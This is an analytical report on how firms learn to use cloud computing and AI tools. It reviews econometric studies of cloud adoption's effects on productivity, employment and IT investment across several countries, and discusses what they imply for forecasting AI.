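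The year a firm first adopted the technology is therefore a poor starting point for its learning curve. If divisions that have just started do half of a firm's computing, the firm as a whole is at about 83% of its experienced divisions' level, even if it first rented a machine ten years ago. Official surveys of AI use have the same weakness, because they count a firm as an adopter from the day its first department starts using AI. Analysts should start a new curve for each new group of users.

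### From wasted computing to output

Compute productivity measures how much of its computing capacity a firm uses. A firm with fully loaded machines scores 100%, even if they are running a useless program or badly written code that needs twice the computing it should.

The savings are also small compared with a firm's total costs. A firm that is 44% more productive needs 31% less computing for the same work. Brand and colleagues cite an estimate that all IT made up 5% of costs in service industries in 2018. Even if all of that were spent on rented machines, four years of learning would reduce total costs by only 1.5%. Learning may also raise sales. *Cloud Computing and Firm Productivity* associates cloud adoption with 6.9% higher sales in the long run, an effect that grows over time. But the 44% is not a gain in output, and if anything carries over to AI, it is how long firms take to learn.

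Some apparent waste could be deliberate spare capacity, but the researchers tested this and found that swings in demand explained less than 1% of the differences between firms. Another concern is that two of the four authors, Brand and Finucane, work at Microsoft, which sells cloud services, and the paper does not name the provider. The finding that customers waste 40% of what they rent is unflattering to the industry, but outsiders cannot rerun the analysis because the data are confidential. Public data from Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure show a similar spread in efficiency but do not provide evidence for the learning curve.

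### What to measure for AI

A literal equivalent for AI would count unused licences as idle machines, and expensive models used for easy tasks as overprovisioned machines. Users seem to match the model to the task to some extent. In its report *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, found that paying users chose its most capable class of model for 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational tasks.

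For most firms, though, using AI badly probably does more harm by wasting staff time and leaving errors undetected. A better measure would compare the usable work people produce per hour, including time spent checking, with what the same people produce after several years of practice. The number of business functions in which a firm uses AI shows how widely it uses the technology rather than how well. Each of the available studies measures only part of that comparison.

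The largest study, by Anthropic, sampled a million conversations from one week in February 2026 and used Claude to judge whether each had succeeded. People who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The difference was 3 points when comparing conversations about the same narrow task, and 4 points after also controlling for the model, the country and the type of use.

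This compares different people at one moment, the same method that overstated how much firms learned over four years of using the cloud. The bias could be worse here, since people who get little from a chatbot can stop using it, and Anthropic does not observe those who stopped. The comparison could also understate learning if experienced users bring harder problems of the same type. A gap of 3 to 5 points is consistent with learning, but an analyst cannot yet estimate a learning curve from it.

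Workplace studies follow people over time but measure less. In *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026), a study of a Microsoft 365 Copilot rollout, staff reported larger gains in productivity and speed as they gained experience, apparently because they had learned which tasks suited the tool. Their ratings of its output and ease of use changed far less. All of these measures are self-reported. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes a trial with over 6,000 Copilot users at sixty organisations, who completed documents 12% faster, and notes that early adjustment is mainly individual. If so, learning to use AI may be even more local than learning to use the cloud, with each employee starting again rather than each division.

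Some of what people learn does not depend on the tool. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study of a call centre, which found that when the AI assistant broke down, workers who had been using it still handled chats faster than before they had it. They had presumably learned better ways of answering customers, which they would keep if the model changed.

Randomised trials would be the best way to measure learning, but they are becoming difficult to run. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source programmers by 20% in early 2025. It began a larger experiment that August to see how the effect was changing. Many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so METR considers the new results unreliable and probably biased against AI. A firm planning a trial should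 start before its staff come to depend on the tool.

### Knowing the tool and knowing the job

Two studies appear to disagree about which skills matter. In a randomised experiment reported in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), people taught themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. The model helped on average. Skill at drawing out, filtering and checking the model's answers predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People with little of that skill gained little or did worse. Giving participants concept maps narrowed the differences, so a firm may be able to replace some individual learning with a standard procedure.

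By contrast, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that knowledge of the task made a large difference. The study covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Sessions by novices at the task ended in verified success 15% of the time, against 28% to 33% for people at intermediate level or above. As with cloud, most of the gain came early, between the novice and intermediate levels, but these levels measure knowledge of the task rather than time spent with the tool.

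The two findings are compatible if people need some knowledge of a subject to check an answer and both groups in the experiment were still gaining that knowledge. The Claude Code result also has a weakness, because Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, partly by noting whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A user whose session went badly for reasons unrelated to expertise could look like a novice.

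### Whether new models reset the learning

A virtual machine from 2019 works much like one from 2023, but AI users get a new model every few months. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a better model's benefit depends on users changing what they do. In December 2023, they asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by describing it to an image generator, either OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3. People with the newer model produced closer copies. The researchers then ran the descriptions written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3, which gave 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people writing different descriptions for DALL-E 3. When GPT-4 rewrote the descriptions, 58% of the improvement disappeared.

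So people who keep their old habits can lose about half of the benefit of an upgrade, at least with image generators of that period. But the participants found the better descriptions by trial and error in sessions with a median length of 22 minutes, far less than the four years for cloud. The experiment also doesn't test the problem firms face, because no participant switched from one model to the other.

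*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a question-answering system that moved from Claude 3 Haiku to Nova 2 Lite. The old instructions worked surprisingly well on the new model, and neither manual nor automatic revision produced clearly better ones. Users' habits also seem to carry over to new models. According to The Decoder's account of an Anthropic study from February 2026, Claude Code users let the agent do more without approval as they gained experience, and this increase was steady rather than jumping with each new model. Delegation is a doubtful measure of skill, though, since experienced users of Anthropic's chat product hand over fewer tasks outright than new users do.

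Changes in the product may matter more than changes in the model. In its June report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that a blog post typically took 13 rounds of conversation in its chat products but a single instruction in Claude Code. Users also left more decisions to Claude Code than to the chat products when both used the same class of model. Someone who is good at steering a conversation now has to learn to specify a whole job in advance and check the result.

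Better models could also make learning unnecessary. Jahani and colleagues represent this with a formula in which output quality is 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the model's capability, s the user's skill and x the effort spent on instructions. If each unit of effort reduces the user's payoff by k, the best choice of effort gives a quality of 1 − k/(θs). If k is 0.1 and θ is 0.5, a user with a skill of 0.5 reaches a quality of 0.6, and one with a skill of 1 reaches 0.8. Doubling θ raises these to 0.8 and 0.9, which halves the gap.

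That result depends on the task having a ceiling, since nobody can do better than a perfect copy of a picture. At work, people can use a better model for harder tasks. Anthropic estimates that the value of the average Claude Code session rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. In sessions that produced code, success rates rose for people in software occupations and for everyone else, but the gap between them stayed at five points.

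*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pooled studies of AI-assisted programming from 2022 to 2025. The estimated gain settled at about a third of a standard deviation while the models improved greatly. But the estimate is a running average of all studies to date, so a large rise in the latest ones would barely move it. Its stability therefore doesn't show that better models add little by themselves.

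Cloud data give a rough estimate of how much experience firms lose when they change products. Firms that tried a new type of virtual machine were 16.5% less productive with it than with their existing types. This was about half the shortfall of a new division, so roughly half of their experience carried over. Suppose a firm changes its AI product every year, loses 16.5% of its efficiency each time and recovers two-thirds of the loss within the year, as new divisions did. On average, it would be about 10% less efficient than it could be with a product it knew well. A forecaster who accepts the analogy should treat this as a permanent reduction rather than a delay that ends after four years, and replace the figure once someone has tracked the same users through a change of product.

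## Estimating what cloud did to the firms that adopted it

To forecast productivity from cloud's record, an analyst has to know whether adopting cloud led firms to sell more, produce more per worker or hire more people. Researchers in five countries have estimated these effects, with results ranging from about 6% to more than 150%. Much of that range comes from differences in method and in which firms the estimates describe.

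### The problem with comparing adopters and non-adopters

It is hard to estimate the cloud's effect by comparing firms that use it with firms that don't, because the two groups also differ in other ways. *Let's Switch to the Cloud* (Duso and Schiersch, 2022) combined official surveys of IT use in German manufacturing with data on output and investment for 2014 and 2016. Manufacturers that used the cloud had 24% more value added per worker than those that did not (value added is sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services). But the cloud users were also about four times as large, averaging 1,755 employees against 417. They owned more machinery, and 88% of them employed IT staff, compared with 67% of the others.

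When Duso and Schiersch compared manufacturers with similar workforces and capital in the same industry and state, the gap fell to 6%. When they also tried to correct for differences missing from their data, it rose to 46%. All three figures come from the same 1,860 observations.

Statistical controls remove only measured differences between firms, and good management is hard to measure. Selection can also make the effect of cloud look too small, for example if struggling firms move to the cloud to save money. The German estimate rose from 6% to 46% because the correction for selection implied that adoption was less likely among manufacturers that were more productive for reasons the data did not record.

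### How an instrumental variable works

An instrumental variable is an outside influence that makes some firms more likely to adopt and has no other connection with how well they do. Suppose a telephone company brings fast broadband to some towns and not to others, purely for engineering reasons. In the towns with fast broadband, 40% of firms use the cloud, compared with 30% elsewhere, and average sales are 2% higher. The broadband has persuaded 10 firms in every 100 to adopt. If it affects sales in no other way, those 10 firms must account for the whole difference:

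effect of cloud = difference in sales ÷ difference in adoption = 2% ÷ 0.10 = 20%

This calculation compares towns rather than adopters with non-adopters, and well-run firms should be equally common in both kinds of town. In practice, researchers run two regressions. The first predicts adoption from the instrument, and the second relates the outcome to predicted adoption.

Dividing by a small number magnifies errors, though. Suppose fast broadband also raises every firm's sales by 1%, because customers can order online more easily. Cloud then accounts for only half of the difference, and its true effect is 10%, but the calculation still gives 20%. The less an instrument changes adoption, the more the calculation magnifies errors like this, along with chance differences between towns. Researchers therefore report an F-statistic, which measures how well the instrument predicts adoption. By a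 common rule of thumb, estimates are unreliable if the F-statistic is below 10. No equivalent test can prove that an instrument has no other route to the outcome, so researchers have to argue the point from circumstantial evidence.

### Fibre broadband in the UK

DeStefano and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to do this for cloud. They had data on 8,251 British firms for 2008, 2013 and 2015, and counted every firm as a non-user in 2008. A quarter of the firms were at most ten years old in 2008. The study calls these "young" and the rest "incumbents". The main equation compares each firm with itself over time:

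log(outcome) = firm's own level + year effect + β × (uses cloud) + controls + error

The firm's own level accounts for anything about the firm that stays the same, such as its industry, its location or a lasting difference in management. The year effect accounts for national booms and recessions. The instruments are meant to address what remains, which is changes that happened to a firm at about the time it adopted cloud.

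Both instruments come from the UK's fibre programme, which equipped about 30% of telephone exchanges between 2009 and 2014. The first is whether a firm's exchange had fibre in the previous year, and the second is that variable multiplied by the firm's distance from the exchange. Older broadband sent data much more slowly than it received it, which made storing files in the cloud inconvenient, and fibre removed this imbalance. Distance mattered because the last stretch of the connection still ran over copper, so speed fell from about 80 megabits per second with 200 metres of cable to 17 with 2,000 metres. Cloud computing played no part in the choice of exchange sites, some of which date from the 19th century.

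In the first stage, fibre raised the probability of using the cloud by 10.3 percentage points for a firm next to the exchange, and this effect shrank by 2.6 points with each kilometre of distance. For the median firm, 1.1 kilometres away, the effect was about 7.4 points. The F-statistic was 25 for all firms and 13 when the researchers estimated separate effects for young firms and incumbents.

Fibre should have made little difference to speed beyond about a kilometre, yet firms more than two kilometres from their exchange were still 5.6 percentage points more likely to adopt cloud once the exchange had fibre. This may be because the researchers measured the straight-line distance to the exchange, while speed depends on the length of cable to the nearest street cabinet. But places with fibre may also have differed in some other way that encouraged cloud use.

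Fibre might have gone first to places that were already booming. To check, DeStefano and colleagues followed firms year by year and compared them with firms whose exchange never got fibre during the period. Before fibre arrived, trends in employment, sales and sales per worker did not differ between the two groups. Afterwards, employment grew at firms within a kilometre of the exchange but not at those farther away. A local boom would have helped both nearer and farther firms, so this is good evidence that connection speed mattered.

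The researchers also dropped firms founded after 2008 and firms that had moved, since these firms might have chosen their sites for the broadband. They then tested whether fibre predicted 13 other kinds of technology use, including online sales, mobile phones and software for managing customers, and found almost no connection. Fast broadband could still have helped young firms in a way the surveys did not cover, but that benefit would have to matter mainly to young firms close to an exchange.

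### From 0.938 to 14.3% a year

For employment at young firms, the estimate of β is 0.938. The outcome is in logarithms, so the effect is exp(0.938) = 2.55. A young firm that adopted ended up with 2.55 times as many workers as it would have had without the cloud, a gain of about 155%. DeStefano and colleagues spread this over the seven years from 2008 to 2015:

exp(0.938/7) − 1 = exp(0.134) − 1 = 14.3% a year

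The sales estimate of 1.031 likewise gives 15.9% a year, or 180% over seven years. For comparison, employment at young firms grew by an average of 6.4% a year and sales by 12.4%. These firms were small, so a large percentage increase doesn't necessarily mean many more employees. A firm that would have had 17 employees without cloud would have about 43 with it.

The annual rate spreads the total growth over seven years only by convention. A firm that adopted in 2011 had four years to grow, so the same total would mean 26% a year. The annual rate is therefore a poor input to a forecast, and there is no basis for extending it beyond the seven years. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 367% over the whole period, or 5% to 25% a year.

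For incumbents, the estimated effects are 0.133 for employment and 0.345 for sales, and neither differs significantly from zero. These results don't establish that cloud had no effect, since the interval for employment runs from −25% to +73%. Incumbents that adopted cloud did reorganise, closing more of their sites and opening fewer. In both age groups, cloud moved the average employee around 20 kilometres farther from headquarters.

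The productivity results need more caution. DeStefano and colleagues estimate that sales per worker rose by 130% at young firms (0.831 in logs) and by 89% at incumbents (0.638). They describe the incumbents' gains as weaker, but the difference between the two log estimates is smaller than the standard error of either.

The productivity estimates are also inconsistent with the sales and employment estimates. The log of sales per worker equals log sales minus log employment, so the productivity estimate should equal the difference between the other two, apart from small differences between the samples. For young firms, 1.031 − 0.938 is 0.093, a gain of 10% rather than 130%. For incumbents, 0.345 − 0.133 is 0.212, a gain of 24% rather than 89%, which would mean incumbents gain more than young firms. The study's plain regressions have the same inconsistency on a smaller scale. A possible cause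 is that the employment and productivity figures come from different sources, since the study uses both a business register and an annual survey. Until someone explains the gap, 89% and 130% are too unreliable to use in a forecast.

### Which firms the UK estimate describes

Even if the instruments are perfect, the 155% measures only the average effect on young firms that adopted because of fibre, which economists call a local average treatment effect. This can be very different from the average effect on all adopters. Firms that would have used the cloud anyway, or would have stayed away regardless, do not behave differently when fibre arrives, so they do not contribute to the estimate.

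In the UK sample, 44% of firms used the cloud in 2015, and fibre accounted for about 7 percentage points of adoption at the median distance, so perhaps one adopter in six adopted because of fibre. Suppose that, out of 100 firms, 7 adopted because of fibre and gained 155%, while another 37 would have adopted anyway and gained 20%. The average gain among adopters would be (7 × 155% + 37 × 20%) ÷ 44 = 41%. Applying the 155% to all 44 adopters would overstate the total gain almost fourfold. The 20% is invented, because an instrument can't be used to estimate the gain for firms whose choice it did not change.

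Firms that adopted cloud because they got fibre may well have gained more from it than most, since fast uploads mattered to them. Fibre raised the use of cloud databases by 7.7 percentage points, but that of cloud finance software by only 3.6. It also had a larger effect on young firms. Among firms next to the exchange, it raised cloud adoption by 17 points for young firms and 11.5 for incumbents.

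DeStefano and colleagues' instrumental estimates are larger than those from a plain regression with the same controls. They attribute the gap to young firms' greater response to fibre, but that cannot explain why it remains among young firms alone, where the estimated employment gain is 42% in the plain regression and 155% with the instrument. Wrong answers to the survey's cloud question could explain part of the gap, since they would probably bias the plain estimate towards zero. So could some other benefit of fibre, whose effect the instrument would magnify.

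A local effect is still useful for judging the policy that led those firms to adopt the cloud. DeStefano and colleagues calculate that the fibre programme made the average young firm 13 percentage points more likely to use the cloud, which raised employment at young firms by about 32% by 2015 and UK employment by about 4%. This calculation applies the effect to the right firms, but it counts every job that moved from a rival as a new one, so the 4% is probably much too high.

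### Broadband in Germany and Australia, lightning in France

The German estimate of 46% also relies on broadband, but it is less reliable. Duso and Schiersch used the availability of 16-megabit connections in each municipality to predict cloud use. The relationship was weak in manufacturing, with a coefficient just over twice its standard error. In services, availability did not predict cloud use, probably because most service firms were in cities that already had good broadband.

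The selection model then has to rely on its other predictors of adoption. Two of these, having IT staff and the share of sales online, appear in the adoption equation but not the productivity equation, although both could easily affect productivity directly. This matters most for the finding that cloud raised productivity by 122% in information and communication services, which is based on 500 observations and has a confidence interval from 5% to 370%. Duso and Schiersch found no effect in business services or other services. They could not compare firms with themselves over time, because only 281 of their 2,937 firms appear in both years.

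*Head in the cloud* (McMillan, Murray and colleagues, 2022), a staff paper for the Australian government's Productivity Commission, tried using the rollout of the national broadband network as an instrument for cloud use, but dropped it. The rollout was only weakly correlated with cloud use, and the estimated effects were so large that the researchers did not believe them. This is a reason to be a little wary of the UK study, where a similar instrument also gave very large effects. But the UK researchers had a stronger first stage, data on the same firms over time, and the comparison between near and far firms.

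*Scaling up to the cloud* (Caldarola and Fontanelli, 2024) uses lightning in France to estimate how cloud adoption affected firms. Lightning damages equipment and interrupts connections, so good broadband costs more to provide where strikes are frequent. The study covers 21,886 survey responses from firms with at least 10 employees, for 2015, 2017 and 2019. It does not treat firms that used the cloud only for email as cloud users, and it excludes IT service firms, which may sell cloud services themselves.

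On average, French cloud users' sales grew by about 6% more over five years, or 1.2% a year, though the estimate is only marginally significant. In this case, correcting for selection lowered the estimate. In a version of the model that also accounts for online selling and data analysis, the plain regression gives 8.8% and the corrected one gives 5.7%.

The French survey recorded cloud use at the end of the five years, so a firm that grew first and bought cloud services afterwards would look as if the cloud had helped it grow. Caldarola and Fontanelli repeated the analysis with cloud use measured at the start and found similar results.

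The study's measure of lightning is less random than lightning itself may be. It appears to count strikes per inhabitant, which gives a thinly populated rural district a higher score than a town with the same weather. The study controls for region but not for whether a firm is in a town or the countryside. The effect sizes are also odd, because doubling the lightning measure lowers the share of firms with fast broadband by about a quarter of a percentage point but lowers cloud use by about 1.4 points. Either the study's threshold for fast broadband, 100 megabits, misses the connections that mattered, or the lightning measure reflects something else that affects cloud use.

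### Estimates that do without geography

After dropping the instrument, McMillan and colleagues used a causal forest, a machine-learning method for finding the kinds of firm in which a treatment seems to work best. It splits firms into groups by size, industry and other features, choosing the splits that make the apparent effect of cloud differ most between groups. It then compares cloud users with non-users within each final group and averages the results over many such sets of splits.

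In about 12,000 observations, Australian cloud users paid higher wages and had higher revenue per worker than comparable firms. The differences were larger for firms that rented processing power and for firms in remote areas, which may have used the cloud to reach distant customers.

A causal forest can match firms only on what the data record. The Australian data covered exports, debt, spending on innovation and much else, but the results suggest that something was missing. Many firms that had adopted the cloud seemed to have lost from it, and many that would have gained had not adopted it. The researchers call the share of losers implausibly high and are unsure whether their average effects are causal.

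*Cloud Computing and Firm Productivity* infers cloud adoption at large American companies from their demand for workers with cloud skills. It estimates that adoption raises sales by 6.9% in the long run, using a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a firm's sales after adoption with the change over the same years at firms that had not adopted. This version of the design allows firms to adopt in different years and the effect to vary between firms.

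This design assumes that adopters and other firms were following the same trend, even if they differed in other ways. A company that plans to expand may well hire cloud engineers first, and the estimated effect would then include growth that the cloud did not cause. Estimates from several other methods, including an instrumental variable, also show productivity gains. Measuring adoption by hiring probably picks out the more serious projects, since a firm can subscribe to web-based accounting software without recruiting anyone.

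*Economies Before Scale* (Jin and McElheran, 2024), the largest study, uses census data on more than 26,000 American factories a year from 2006 to 2014. It separates spending on outsourced IT, which includes cloud services, from investment in a factory's own IT. Of its roughly 240,000 observations, about 41,000 come from factories no more than five years old, a group that most earlier research on IT missed.

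Outsourced IT raised productivity more at young plants than at old ones, and this advantage faded quickly with age. Outsourcing also improved young plants' chances of survival, while investing in their own IT reduced those chances. Owning IT appeared to raise productivity at plants of all ages, but part of that gain at young plants arose because those that invested and then failed had dropped out of the data.

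Jin and McElheran could not separate cloud from other outsourced IT, but they point to the timing as evidence that cloud mattered. Young plants' gains from outsourcing became significant only after 2009, when cloud services suitable for businesses were becoming available, while their gains from owned IT did not change. This supports the cloud explanation, although the recession of those years may also have made avoiding fixed costs more valuable.

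### The estimates side by side

| Study | Firms and outcome | Who gained | Size of effect | Did cloud replace IT investment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeStefano and colleagues | UK firms, 2008–2015; employment and sales | Young firms | Employment +155%, sales +180% over seven years, for young firms swayed by fibre | Yes, IT investment per worker fell by 42% |
| Jin and McElheran | US factories, 2006–2014; productivity and survival | Plants up to five years old | Higher productivity and survival from outsourced IT | Outsourcing's share of IT spending rose, but young plants kept investing |
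| Duso and Schiersch | German firms, 2014 and 2016; value added per worker | Manufacturing; information and communication services | +46% and +122% | No effect found |
| Caldarola and Fontanelli | French firms, 2015–2019; sales growth | Small firms most | +6% over five years on average | – |
| *Cloud Computing and Firm Productivity* | US listed firms; sales | Adopters on average | +6.9% in the long run | – |
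| McMillan and colleagues | Australian firms, 2013–2018; wages and turnover per worker | Remote firms most | Positive on average | – |

The two estimates near 6% cover adopters in general, while the UK figures cover young firms that needed fast broadband. That difference alone could explain much of the range. The French and American studies also measure sales, which rise simply because a firm gets bigger, while the German study measures output per worker.

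The studies disagree about which cloud services matter. In France, plain regressions link storage to 7.9% more growth over five years and software to about 3%, but show no gain from rented computing power. In Australia, rented computing power had the largest effects. Caldarola and Fontanelli suggest that French firms had not yet had time to benefit from advanced uses that need a lot of computing. A simpler explanation is that few small Australian firms rented computing power in 2019, and those that did differed from other firms in ways that even a long list of controls would miss.

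### Young firms or small ones?

Most young firms are small, so the effects of age and size are easy to confuse. The British and American studies found the largest gains among young firms. Caldarola and Fontanelli found that gains varied with size but not age. They estimated that a firm with ten times the sales of another gained about 4 percentage points less over five years, and allowing the effect to vary with age made little difference. But the average firm in their sample was about 30 years old, so the study may have had too few young firms to detect an effect of age.

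The German results seem to contradict both. In the journal version of the study, *Let's Switch to the Cloud* (Duso and Schiersch, 2025), cloud raised labour productivity at large firms, particularly in manufacturing, and had no effect at small ones.

Separating growth from productivity resolves much of this conflict. The appendix to the UK study splits firms by age and by size, with small firms defined as those below 50 employees. Employment rose significantly at small firms, including small incumbents, but not at large ones. Sales per worker rose at large firms but not at small ones. The British data therefore roughly match the French on growth and the German on productivity. Perhaps small firms use the cloud to expand, while large ones use it to get more from their existing staff. But the F-statistic for this split is only about 6, and the doubts about the UK figures for sales per worker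 apply here too.

Jin and McElheran instead attribute the gains among young businesses to uncertainty. Renting is most valuable to a firm that does not know how much computing it will need. They found that even older plants gained more from outsourced IT when conditions were uncertain. New plants of established companies gained from it only when the industry was new to the company, although their parent companies could presumably have afforded servers. Size and limited access to finance did not explain the results as well. If Jin and McElheran are right, age and size are both rough indicators of how uncertain a firm's future is.

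All these subgroup findings warrant caution, because two of them changed between drafts. According to Duso and Schiersch, the 2020 draft of the UK study found that cloud increased growth at both young and established firms and had no significant effect on productivity. The version that DeStefano and colleagues published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2023 found that cloud increased growth only at young firms but raised productivity at both. The German study's headline result was about differences between sectors in 2022 and between firm sizes in 2025. Revision is normal and often improves a paper, but these changes show how sensitive subgroup results are to choices that readers of the final version never see.

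### Why Britain and Germany disagree about IT investment

In the UK, firms that adopted the cloud cut their IT investment per employee by 42%. Incumbents cut it by 48%, while the change at young firms was not statistically significant. These figures come from plain regressions that compare each firm with itself over time, though the researchers say they also hold with the fibre instruments. Duso and Schiersch expected the same result in Germany but found no effect in any sector.

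The two studies probably measured different things. The German question about IT investment focuses on software and databases, while cloud most obviously replaces servers. In *Cloud computing ICT investments and productivity*, Niebel and Schomburg (2024) used data on 19 industries in 17 European countries and found that cloud replaced investment in IT hardware, especially in services, but not IT investment in general. Their result is consistent with both studies.

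The German method would also tend to hide a reduction. Duso and Schiersch compared firms that had the same stock of IT at the end of the previous year. If a firm had moved to the cloud three years earlier and let its servers run down, its stock would already be low, and the comparison would treat that as a starting condition rather than a result of the cloud. Their corrected estimate for manufacturing is negative, at −1.4 with a standard error of 1.3, which is consistent with a large fall.

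Among the British firms, incumbents cut their investment, while young firms grew. The young firms invested about as much per worker as before while adding workers, so their total IT investment probably rose. Renting may still have helped them by sparing them fixed costs, since they might have had to invest even more without the cloud. But the fall in investment at incumbents is not evidence that it did.

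### Which findings to rely on

The best-supported finding is that cloud helped at least some kinds of firm. All six studies found a group of adopters that sold or produced more, and none found a loss on average. The studies have different weaknesses, so a single flaw is unlikely to explain why they agree, although studies that find no effect may be harder to publish.

The plain UK regression is a better guide to the average effect than the instrumental estimate, even though it corrects for less, because it covers all adopters and compares each firm with itself. It gives 16% higher sales and 8% higher employment, which implies about 7% more sales per worker. The study's direct estimate of sales per worker is 14% higher, and the gap between the two figures is again unexplained. The plain German regression gives 6% more value added per worker in manufacturing, and smaller or less certain differences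 elsewhere. A reasonable starting range for an adopter's gain in output per worker is therefore about 5% to 15% over several years, with the lower half more likely. Selection could have biased these estimates in either direction, so a cautious forecast should extend the range to zero.

Studies in two countries, using quite different methods, found larger gains at young businesses. This makes the finding more credible than the French result on firm size or the German result on sectors, each of which depends on one doubtful instrument. However, the estimated gain of 14.3% a year comes from a single fibre programme and should not be generalised beyond it.

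The evidence is thinnest for employment, because only the UK study, out of the six, reports an effect on the number of people a firm employs. The others measure sales, wages, survival or output per worker. A forecast of jobs based on cloud's effect on adopting firms therefore depends almost entirely on the UK data. Those data show a large but imprecise increase in employment at young firms and no clear change at incumbents, which made up three-quarters of the sample.

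## Looking for cloud in industry and national statistics

If cloud raised output per worker by 5% to 15% at the firms that adopted it, industry and national statistics should show some sign of it. Economists have looked and found little. The firm studies could be wrong, but gains at individual firms can also shrink or vanish when added up across firms, and official statistics measure rented computing poorly.

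### From firms to totals

The simplest estimate of the total effect is a multiplication:

gain in output per worker = adopters' share of output × effect per adopter

The formula uses shares of output rather than shares of firms because a 10% gain at a car maker adds more to total output than a 10% gain at a café. Estimating the effect on growth requires the change in the share over the period, because once adoption stops rising, productivity stays at its higher level but the technology no longer adds to growth.

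The employment-weighted rate of cloud adoption in Europe was about 70% in 2025, using American employment shares as weights. If its log-odds rose as fast as those of the unweighted share of firms using cloud, the rate was about 30% in 2014. Using employment shares to approximate output shares, adopters' share of output rose by about 40 percentage points. If cloud raised each adopter's productivity by 5%, it would have added 0.40 × 5% = 2% to national productivity over those eleven years, or about 0.2% a year. A 15% gain per adopter would have added 6%, or about 0.5% a year. National productivity growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next, so cloud's effect would be hard to see even if the firm estimates were right.

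The formula can also give the wrong answer, for example when the firms that gain most are small, as in Caldarola and Fontanelli's French data. A 50% gain at firms that produce 1% of output adds only 0.5% to the total.

Sales taken from rivals can also inflate the estimated effect per adopter. Suppose adopters and non-adopters each have half of a market that isn't growing. If the adopters' sales rise by 3% and the others' fall by 3%, a study comparing the two groups finds a gain of 6%, even though total sales haven't changed. This is a particular worry for the British and French studies, which mainly measured growth in sales and employment.

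Gains that adopters pass on to customers are harder to trace. If adopters cut prices, their revenue per worker may not rise, but national statisticians adjust for prices and count the gain as higher real output. If adopters instead offer a faster or more reliable service at the old price, the gain may not appear anywhere in the statistics.

### European industries

Industry averages partly avoid this problem because they include both the firms that lost sales and the firms that won them. Niebel and Schomburg related the share of firms using cloud in each industry to that industry's investment and productivity between 2014 and 2020. They compared each industry in each country with itself over time and controlled for changes common to all of them in a given year. For most of the period, the survey asked about cloud only every second year, so they ran each test both on the raw data (845 observations)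 and with the gaps filled by linear interpolation (1,224).

In the raw data, a rise of 10 percentage points in cloud adoption was associated with about 7% less investment in computer hardware. With the gaps in the data filled in, the estimate falls to about 4% and is not statistically significant. Neither investment in software and communications equipment nor the total changed detectably. That is plausible, because few firms replaced all their own systems. In a KPMG survey that Niebel and Schomburg cite, only 9% of 478 German companies planned to move all their systems to the cloud, and 21% used it mainly to supplement their existing equipment.

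The fall in hardware investment came from services. The estimate for manufacturing is positive, but its standard error is more than three times as large, so it is too imprecise to show whether manufacturers behaved differently.

Niebel and Schomburg found no significant link between cloud use and labour productivity, measured as value added per hour worked, across all industries. But their estimate is too imprecise to show that cloud has no effect or to count against the firm studies. The coefficient of 0.044 implies that an industry in which every firm used cloud would produce about 4% more per hour than one in which none did. The 95% confidence interval runs from −8% to +18%, which includes the full 0% to 15% range from the firm studies.

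The estimate for manufacturing alone is much larger, equivalent to about 30%, but it is significant only at the 10% level. It has the same sign as Duso and Schiersch's German result. In services that make little use of digital technology, the link is strongly negative. Taken literally, that estimate means full adoption would lower output per hour by 38%, and no firm-level study found anything like that. One possible cause is the pandemic, since the data end in 2020, when hotels and restaurants lost much of their business as more firms moved online. Niebel and Schomburg present all of these results as correlations.

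Such data can easily mislead. Without the adjustment for common yearly changes, the coefficient on cloud triples to 0.127 and becomes highly significant. Cloud adoption rose almost everywhere in these years, so it correlates with anything else that was rising.

Earlier work at the OECD found a clearer link. *Digitalisation and Productivity* (Gal, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2019) combined industry adoption rates with individual firms' accounts from 19 EU countries and Turkey for 2010 to 2015, about 1.5 million yearly observations. The study tested whether a firm's TFP grew faster when more firms in its industry used cloud. This approach captures both the effect of the firm's own use and any gains from suppliers or competitors that use cloud, but cannot separate them.

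If the relationship is causal, a 10-point increase in cloud adoption raises the average firm's TFP growth by 0.9 percentage points at first, and its level of TFP by 3.5% after five years. The link was strong in manufacturing but not significant in services, as in Niebel and Schomburg's data. Highly productive firms gained most from digital technologies in general, and shortages of skilled staff reduced the gains.

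The 3.5% estimate is probably too high. If only adopters gain, each must gain 35%, far more than most firm studies found. Applied to the rise in European cloud adoption between 2014 and 2025, the estimate implies about 12% higher TFP, or 1% a year, which is hard to reconcile with the slow growth that Gal and colleagues were trying to explain. The likely reason is that they had only one average adoption rate per industry and country for the whole period. They could therefore show that productivity grew faster in industries with more cloud use, but not that adoption came first. The only technology for which they could test the timing was business-planning software, and those results held.

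The figure could also be too low, because the study leaves out the gain from workers and sales moving to more productive firms. Gal and colleagues cite research by Bartelsman and others that found broadband had no significant effect on productivity within firms but a positive effect in the aggregate. Such movement could explain the difference. So the sales that adopters take from rivals can still benefit the economy if the adopters produce more per worker.

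### How renting changes measured productivity

National accounts treat a server that a firm buys as an investment, but one that it rents as a purchased input, like electricity. Value added excludes purchased inputs, so switching from buying to renting lowers value added per worker even if the firm works as before.

Suppose a firm has ten workers, sales of €1,000,000 and purchased inputs of €400,000. Its capital costs €200,000 a year, including €30,000 for servers. It then sells the servers and rents the same computing power.

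| Thousands of euros | Owns servers | Rents for 30 | Rents for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Purchased inputs | 400 | 430 | 420 |
| Value added | 600 | 570 | 580 |
| Value added per worker | 60 | 57 | 58 |
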